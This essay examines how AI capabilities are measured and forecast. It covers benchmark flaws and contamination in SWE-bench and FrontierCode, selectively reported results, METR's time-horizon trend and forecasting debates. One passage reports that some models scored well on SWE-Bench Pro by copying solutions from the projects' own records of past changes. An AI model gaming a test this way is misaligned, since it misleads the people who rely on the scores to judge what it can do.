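SWE-bench, released in 2023, seems much closer to real work. Each problem is a real fault report or request from one of 12 open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before a person fixed it, and has to make the fix itself. It gets credit only if its code passes every hidden test, and these tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

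Many of the original 2,294 problems in SWE-bench were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. It published these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and developers came to report scores on it whenever they released a leading model.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

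This percentage applies only to the problems OpenAI had picked out, which a good model kept failing. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If none of the 82 could be solved from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. A model at 80.9% could then have improved by at most 2.7 percentage points.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem involved changing pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a programmer who chose any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests also checked work that the description left out. For example, the description of a problem from the mathematics library SymPy covered one fault, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.

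These flaws make models look worse than they are, whereas contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, makes them look better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. A model trained on the original fix can pass a problem with a hidden requirement, while a better programmer who has never seen the fix fails.

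OpenAI looked for more contamination by having GPT-5 question three models over up to 15 rounds, using the problems and their original fixes. All three reproduced some of the material. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact line numbers of a fix.

Memorised answers don't show that a model can't program, but they make its score hard to interpret. Suppose it remembers enough to pass a fraction m of the problems and can solve a fraction p of the others by itself. Its score is then

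s = m + (1 − m)p.

A score of 80% could mean that the model remembers 20% of the problems and can solve 75% of the rest, or that it remembers half and can solve 60% of the rest. Nobody knows what share of the problems a model remembers. Landgrebe and Smith cite a 2026 review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method of detecting contamination works consistently. They also cite an experiment in which researchers hid a wrong option in each multiple-choice question and some commercial models could guess it. It is hard to see how the models could do this without having seen the questions.

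### The search for a better coding test

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reports a separate check of the whole set, had put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

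These figures make the highest scores look suspicious. The engineers thought the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests were too lenient. In about another 25%, a sound solution might well fail, so a model working only from the descriptions should score no more than about 75%. Yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The engineers may have been too strict, or the model may have guessed some of the hidden requirements or already known some of the fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

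A project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into its code, may reject even a correct solution. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, cite experiments by the evaluation organisation METR in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote changes that maintainers would reject. FrontierCode, made by the coding company Cognition, is meant to measure whether maintainers would accept a model's work.

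More than 20 maintainers wrote the original 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They divided their requirements into blockers, which would stop them accepting a change, and less important ones, such as style. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other requirements it meets and how important they are. When a model writes its own tests, the graders run them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail because a test that passes has not detected the fault.

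One FrontierCode task was to write a new function that prints warnings, for use throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. This broke one of the maintainers' blocking requirements. FrontierCode therefore measures more than whether a program works today, and a low score doesn't mean the model's code fails to run.

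In October 2026 Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0*, a harder version with larger tasks. It puts more weight on what a good programmer would infer without being told, such as that a reported fault also occurs in a neighbouring part of the code. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%.

The table compares three models on older and newer versions of two coding benchmarks. The figures come from Cognition's announcement of the new version and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, which it built by further training Kimi K3.

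| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% | 44.2% | 17.7% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the three models are within five points of each other, with SWE-2 ahead. On version 4.0, Astra's score is more than twice SWE-2's. The older test was saturated, meaning that systems scored too high on it for their scores to be used to distinguish them. Anyone who relied on it would have concluded that SWE-2 was at least as capable as Astra at this kind of work.

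The drop in scores from FrontierCode 1.1 to 2.0 is harder to explain. Astra kept about four fifths of its score, while SWE-2 kept less than half. We can't tell from these scores alone whether SWE-2 is worse at large tasks or its training suited the earlier test unusually well.

Cognition sells coding agents, so it has a stake in this benchmark's results, although its own model did badly on the new version. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a model also gets zero for any run in which it consulted a source containing the solution. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty tasks, the kind OpenAI found in the two earlier benchmarks. AI models also do some of the grading, and Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that such graders can favour long answers and be swayed by formatting.

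### Results that nobody publishes

A developer can also mislead people with accurate scores if it leaves out the bad ones. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard ranks models by the votes of visitors, who type a prompt and choose the better of two anonymous answers. Landgrebe and Smith describe a study by Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result.

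Testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best score would inflate the result even if all the versions were equally good. Suppose a company tests ten such versions, and each score differs from the true value by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best score will be about 15 points too high. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many versions the company tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on a review of 52 studies, identifies reporting as a widely recognised weakness of AI evaluation.

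Landgrebe and Smith see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They argue that rising scores largely reflect developers' growing skill at raising them. As evidence, they point out that leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified but only about 23% on the newly released SWE-Bench Pro.

They acknowledge that the newer tasks were also harder, which makes the comparison weak evidence of contamination. The comparison was also out of date when they published it in October 2026, since the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had by then passed 80%. That later score is doubtful too, so it doesn't refute them. Their general criticism of the evidence is sound, but we can't use it to work out how much of any particular gain is real.

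### Mitchell's lessons from babies and animals

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers need better methods more than harder benchmarks. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, she proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists can't assume their subjects think like adult humans, so they have had to learn to rule out other explanations for a correct answer.

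Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany in 1904. He answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, even when his trainer was away, and an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. People made these changes without meaning to, and Pfungst couldn't fully suppress his own.

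OpenAI had to guard against a similar mistake when it looked for memorised answers. GPT-5 wrote the questions and had access to the original fixes, so the questions might have revealed them. OpenAI therefore had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks.

Psychologists also keep testing each other's explanations. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later, a different group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the other scenes, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original team objected to details of the new experiment, and in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this kind of argument,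 partly because conferences reward novelty over replication.

Her own group looked for right answers with wrong reasons, using simple puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The group asked people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, to produce the new grid and state the rule. When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples but missed the idea the puzzle was about.

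People and models had taken slightly different versions of the test. People saw coloured squares, while the models received a table of numbers in which, for example, 8 stood for cyan. One model proposed a rule based on the sizes of these numbers, which nobody looking at the colours could have thought of. The number tables also helped the models, which did much worse when they had to work from images. Neither effect would have been visible from the scores alone.

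When a machine that learned from text takes an exam designed for people, its mark supports a narrower conclusion than the same mark would for a person. A person who passes a medical licensing exam can usually also talk to a patient and notice when they look ill, because people who learn what the exam tests generally learn these skills too. Examiners rely on this connection, but it may not hold for the machine.

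Mitchell also asks researchers to vary the questions, study mistakes as carefully as successes, and distinguish competence from performance by checking whether an unrelated difficulty has hidden an ability. For example, some models her group tested could state the right rule for an image but got the size of the grid wrong. Those models are now old, and we can infer little about Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 from their error rates, but the same checks would work on newer models.

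### Problems with no answer key

Mathematicians have a natural supply of open problems, whose solutions can't have leaked into the training data because nobody has found them yet. In 2026, AI systems helped settle some of the best-known ones.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An equilateral triangle with unit sides gives three such pairs from three points, and two of these triangles sharing a side give five pairs from four points. For large n, Erdős used grids in which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

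The Jacobian conjecture is about rules made from polynomials, such as the rule that sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a rule measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks space near each point. For this rule the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial rule, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), undoes it. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial rule undoes the original one.

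By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Mathematicians can check such a counterexample by computing its Jacobian determinant and then showing that it sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that this one is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. It is therefore hard to dismiss the discovery as a lucky hit among a huge number of random guesses.

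The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from an easily described set, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The function is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis for more than 12 trillion zeros, but infinitely many remained. In November 2026 a proof obtained with AI settled the question. No single calculation can confirm the proof, so a mathematician or a proof-checking program has to follow every step.

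Neither memorised answers nor a badly written scoring program can explain any of these results. There is also little room for doubt about construct validity, because the ability in question is settling open problems. The systems may only have combined methods they had read about, but mathematicians do this too, and it doesn't make their proofs any less correct.

In 2025, Stanford HAI warned against inferring expert mathematical reasoning from success on olympiad problems, which are set for talented school students, and it was right that this success wasn't enough to show such reasoning. The research results of 2026 are much better evidence for a similar conclusion, so a claim can turn out to be largely true even though people first believed it on poor grounds.

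A single success of this kind proves that some AI system, with whatever help it had, can solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and that this is feasible with present-day resources. One correct proof is enough to show this, however many failures the developer didn't report.

Failures matter a great deal to a claim about reliability. A model that solved one of the five open problems it tried would be far more capable than one that solved one of 5,000, but a developer could announce the same success in both cases. To tell the cases apart, we would need a list of problems chosen in advance and a record of every attempt.

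It also matters how the work was divided between the model and the people using it. "Found with Fable" could describe a model that worked alone from a one-line request, or a mathematician who used it for months and supplied the main idea. The first would support a much stronger claim about what AI can do by itself. A model may instead formalise a known proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new model did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The task is difficult, but Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the result is not evidence that the model could have discovered one.

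A proof doesn't show how much time and money it took to find. Even on ordinary test questions, the strongest models can be slow and expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first on the company's general index and reports an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. Success in mathematics is also limited evidence of capability in fields such as medicine, where nobody can check an answer as conclusively.

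### Developers who thought they were faster

Researchers can find out whether AI helps with ordinary work by measuring the work itself. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

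Before they started, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Tasks on which they could use it took 19% longer, yet afterwards they still believed that it had reduced the time by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119, but the developer would have guessed 80. The size of the slowdown is quite uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, but even the low end is a slowdown rather than the speedup the developers believed they had seen.

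The same models did well on SWE-bench Verified, where a solution only had to pass the tests. The developers in the trial also had to meet their projects' standards for style, documentation and testing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent some of their time reading work they threw away. They already knew the code well, so a beginner in an unfamiliar project might have benefited more. The trial also measured what people achieved with AI, which depends on how well they use it, not what the models could do alone.

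METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, while the 47 new ones were about 4% faster. The confidence intervals ran from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers, and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so neither result ruled out a small slowdown.

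METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, even on half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. These were probably the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the trial would have underestimated its effect. METR therefore decided to change the design. The developers' reluctance is only weak evidence that the tools had become more useful, because the developers in the first trial had also been confident that AI was saving them time.

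## From past progress to future capability

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had already written the Logic Theorist in 1956, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, tackled puzzles by comparing the current state with the goal and choosing a step that would reduce the difference. Simon believed that people think in much the same way, so he expected better programs of this kind to do all the work people do.

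By 1985 machines could do only a small part of that work. Simon had shown that programs could solve some puzzles, but he had no series of measurements to support an estimate of twenty years. Puzzles with fixed rules were also a poor sample of what people do for a living. His method scaled badly, because the number of possible sequences of steps grows very quickly as a problem gets larger.

Forecasters now have much better data than Simon had. But to extrapolate from it, they still need a measure that tracks the ability they care about, a cause of progress that will keep operating, and a curve of the right shape.

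### Scaling laws

One of the most regular trends in machine learning concerns prediction error. Developers have a model predict text that they kept out of its training, and they call its average error the loss. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe the evidence that loss falls as a power law:

L = aC^(−k)

L is the loss, C is the amount of computation used in training, and a and k are constants. Early studies of several kinds of task found values of k between 0.07 and 0.35. If k is 0.07, ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 15%, and halving the loss takes about 20,000 times as much. If k is 0.35, halving the loss takes about seven times as much computation.

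Engineers save money by using these laws to predict, from tests on small models, which design will do best at full size. Researchers at DeepMind used them to work out how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training data.

A forecast of a model's loss isn't enough to predict which abilities it will have. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small fall might come from slightly better guesses about punctuation or from learning long division, which appears in only a tiny part of the text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore separate a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss follows a power law, from a strong one, that new abilities emerge unpredictably as loss falls. The weak hypothesis is easy to test because it would be false if the loss stopped falling. They argue that nobody can test the strong one as it stands, because it doesn't specify which ability should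 appear or when, so a model's failure to acquire an ability doesn't count against it.

Some apparently sudden abilities may result from how answers are scored, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10, which rises from 11% to 35% to 90% as p rises from 80% to 90% to 99%. Scoring only whole answers can therefore make steady progress on individual digits look like a leap. Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent leaps in the arithmetic of GPT models disappeared when they gave credit for answers that were close to correct.

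This makes abilities look somewhat more predictable. But most people who use a calculator need the whole answer to be right, and a forecaster would still have to know how the loss relates to the accuracy of each digit. The scaling laws also describe training on existing data, whereas developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and software rewards successful attempts.

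### Measuring tasks by human time

METR's time horizon is an attempt to put AI systems from different years on a single scale, measured in time. METR first finds out how long people need for a set of tasks. The suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from tasks that take a few seconds, such as answering a simple question about a programming language, to tasks that take about 30 hours, such as fixing the program that steers a four-wheeled robot when its wheels slip.

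METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without usable timings, METR relies mainly on expert estimates.

METR then runs an AI agent several times on each task and records every run as a success or a failure. Agents generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this pattern:

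p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time people need for a task and p is the agent's probability of success. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A one-hour task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is about 23%. The agent's 80% horizon is about 2.3 halvings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes.

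The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 70 seconds, but this figure would be nearly worthless. According to METR's Thomas Kwa, a main contributor to the original work, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty, because otherwise even an agent that solved every sound task would miss the 99% target.

The four hours in a four-hour horizon refer to how long people take to do a task, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. Someone who already knew the code would often be quicker, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace four hours of an experienced employee's work.

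A system with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. Among tasks about as long as its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that all of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with the success probabilities given by the fitted curve. Retrying a failed task is therefore less likely to succeed than a 50% success rate suggests.

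### How precise the trend is

According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks that took programmers about two seconds, and GPT-4, from 2023, could complete tasks that took them about four minutes. The task length rose to about three hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

METR found that the time horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days), a factor of about 6.9 a year. Measured from 2024, the doubling time is 89 days.

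The recent doubling time depends partly on the tasks used to measure it. With its previous suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. It then added 73 tasks and removed 15. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made progress between them look faster. METR thinks the new suite is better, but its doubling time is also specific to the tasks it contains.

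Estimates for individual models are much less precise than the trend. Opus 4.6's interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours because few tasks were hard enough to test the limits of its ability. When the estimate was still about 14.5 hours, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

Better results on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated 50% horizon because of how the curve is fitted. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed at very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming less steep, which extends the curve towards longer tasks. When METR's Alexander Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

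In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to complete one.

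The doubling time is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons themselves, because an error that affects every task equally multiplies all the horizons by the same factor and doesn't change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain timings. The horizons changed considerably, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

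An error that grows with task length would be more serious. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If its guesses of how long the others take are too high, the latest models look better than they are, and some of the recent acceleration may not be real.

### Has growth begun to slow?

Nothing can keep doubling for ever, and growth that is about to slow can still look exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. Growth along such a curve accelerates up to a turning point halfway to the ceiling, then slows. The best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared in February 2026.

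The fit implied a ceiling of three to four hours, twice the horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours that leading models had in the middle of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, was far above that ceiling, and even the bottom of its wide interval was about five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which the analysis didn't include, had already reached an estimated 4 hours 49 minutes in 2025.

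The S-curve had matched the earlier data closely in part because Ge and colleagues measured the error in minutes. An error of 20 minutes therefore counted the same for a model with a three-hour horizon as for one with a four-minute horizon. METR uses logarithms, so the same error counts much more for the four-minute model. When the curve is fitted in minutes, the last few models determine nearly all of it.

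Ge and colleagues aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. They acknowledged that continued exponential growth was plausible, that they were not offering a rigorous forecast, and that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

They also proposed a more elaborate explanation, in which a model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning:

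h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The functions b and r are separate S-curves for basic ability and reasoning, d is the model's release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The fit put the turning point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. This version stayed close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Both projections were probably too low even before July. The last model in the data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was at 173 minutes, and doubling every 196 days from there gives a little over six hours by early July. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview in May was at least 16 hours.

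The idea behind the formula is still useful. If several technologies multiply one another's effects and each follows an S-curve, their combined effect can grow roughly exponentially as long as new ones keep arriving. Anyone who extends METR's line is therefore assuming further breakthroughs, or much more growth from the existing technologies. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR updated its suite, predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total spending only while that share is small.

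METR declines to fit S-curves because it has seen no slowdown, and because tiny differences in the early data produce very different ceilings. The second reason is a good one for distrusting any particular estimate of the ceiling, but a ceiling could still be near. An S-curve halfway to its ceiling is only a factor of two below the exponential curve it started on. METR's estimates for individual models have often been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so it would take results from several models to see the difference.

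In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), Samuel Hammond defends those who extend the trend. He says people repeatedly underestimate AI because of "exponential blindness", and that OpenAI and Anthropic effectively debunked the S-curve paper by releasing stronger models on the day it appeared. The new models did refute the low ceiling, but two releases can't show how long a trend will last. Hammond's broader argument is also an extrapolation, because it infers from past underestimates that people are underestimating AI now.

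Forecasters have underestimated AI progress, including some who take exponential growth seriously. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already felt much too conservative, although she didn't take the exact horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

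Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that people who don't understand what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If rapid AI progress began seven years ago, the median forecast is another seven years. Under a common assumption about the probabilities, the chance that it ends within two years is 2 / (7 + 2), or about 22%.

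Alexander's rule depends on when one starts counting. Someone who counts only the faster growth since 2024 would expect a much earlier change in that rate. The rule is also a fallback, and he agrees that it's better to understand what causes a trend. For example, engineers could have worked out that ramjets would reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, however steadily aircraft had been getting faster.

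### Equal steps on the chart

Even if the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, some doublings may represent much more progress than others. Nguyen and Fithian looked at which AI systems solved each of METR's tasks to estimate how hard the task is for AI, and compared this with how long it takes people. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

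They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their finding matters more for the future, because nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond the 30 hours that METR's suite covers. If week-long tasks turn out to be little harder for AI than day-long ones, a small improvement in ability could make horizons much longer. If week-long tasks require something new, such as coordinating with other people, horizons might stop growing while systems continue to improve in other ways.

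In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that we have no scale on which equal distances reliably mean equal improvements in capability. If each extra hour of horizon were an equal gain, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, because it raised the horizon from five hours to about twelve. Measured in doublings, the same step was only about 1.3. Lewis therefore thinks that questions about whether AI is "really" accelerating may have no definite answer.

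The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, illustrates the problem. It combines many benchmarks using a formula similar to those in item response theory:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function. Once many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. It can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and the comparison doesn't depend on software tasks alone.

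If α is 1, a model that scores 27% on a benchmark is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so the models are three units apart. These distances depend on the shape of the logistic function, and another reasonable function would give somewhat different ones. The numbers are also arbitrary. GPT-5's index was once 2.7 and is now 150 because Epoch changed the scale.

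Lewis also worries that benchmark designers affect the trend. They aim for tests that current models can partly solve, so a change in how they design tests could be mistaken for a change in the models. The index and METR's horizons both showed an acceleration in 2024, but if the tests behind them changed in similar ways, their agreement is weaker evidence of faster progress than it seems.

AI progress looks like a fairly straight line on the index, while task horizons measured in hours rise exponentially. Lewis argues that both show essentially the same progress on different scales. Nguyen and Fithian provide some support for this, as their estimates of AI ability, once rescaled, almost matched the logarithms of METR's horizons.

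### How long until a working month?

On METR's original trend, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, this would take about 440 days from May 2026, until July 2027. At 196 days per doubling, it would take about 660 days, until early March 2028.

The uncertainty about Mythos Preview's horizon matters even more. The table shows how many days it would take to reach a 167-hour horizon at the rates METR measured over three periods, starting from the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval, the main estimate and the top.

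| Starting horizon | Doubling every 89 days (since 2024) | Doubling every 131 days (since 2023) | Doubling every 196 days (2019–2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 380 | 560 | 840 |
| 16 hours | 300 | 440 | 660 |
| 55 hours | 140 | 210 | 310 |

The longest wait is six times the shortest, even though every entry assumes steady exponential growth. A forecaster who expects the growth rate to change would get an even wider range.

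A model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would fail at about half of tasks of that length. With a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be about 34 hours. Kwa adds that some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds more than 98% of the time, and that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. An agent that needs help half as often may make more complicated mistakes, which take longer to fix.

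The meaning of a month-long task is also unclear. People who work on something for a month usually talk to colleagues and get feedback from a manager. METR's older tasks were all self-contained, so they provided no way to tell whether a model with a month-long horizon would need that feedback.

### From software to "anything"

Software suits AI systems unusually well because they can practise on tasks that a computer marks automatically. METR applied its method to other fields in 2025 and found similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with around two hours for software.

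If the same gap held for a model with a 16-hour horizon in software, its horizon for visual computer use would be between 10 and 24 minutes. Closing that gap would take 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if the computer-use horizon doubled every 131 days, it would reach 16 hours about two years after the software horizon did. The gap may well have narrowed since METR measured it, because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra are much better at using ordinary software. Even so, assuming that one horizon applies to every kind of work can lead to large errors.

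How long a task takes people is sometimes a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. METR found only a weak relationship in video understanding. OpenAI found no relationship between the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours they take, and whether its models could do them. In such cases a time horizon is hard to interpret, because a system may fail at a quick job and succeed at a long one.

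Real software work also differs from benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch index were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models available in September 2026, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

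Naam's comparison has weaknesses. He infers the benchmark horizons from an index, so any error in the conversion carries over. Some of the tasks that staff hand to AI may be impossible. If one short task in five were impossible, even a perfect system could succeed at most 80% of the time. But METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when software checked it. At least some of the gap is therefore very likely real.

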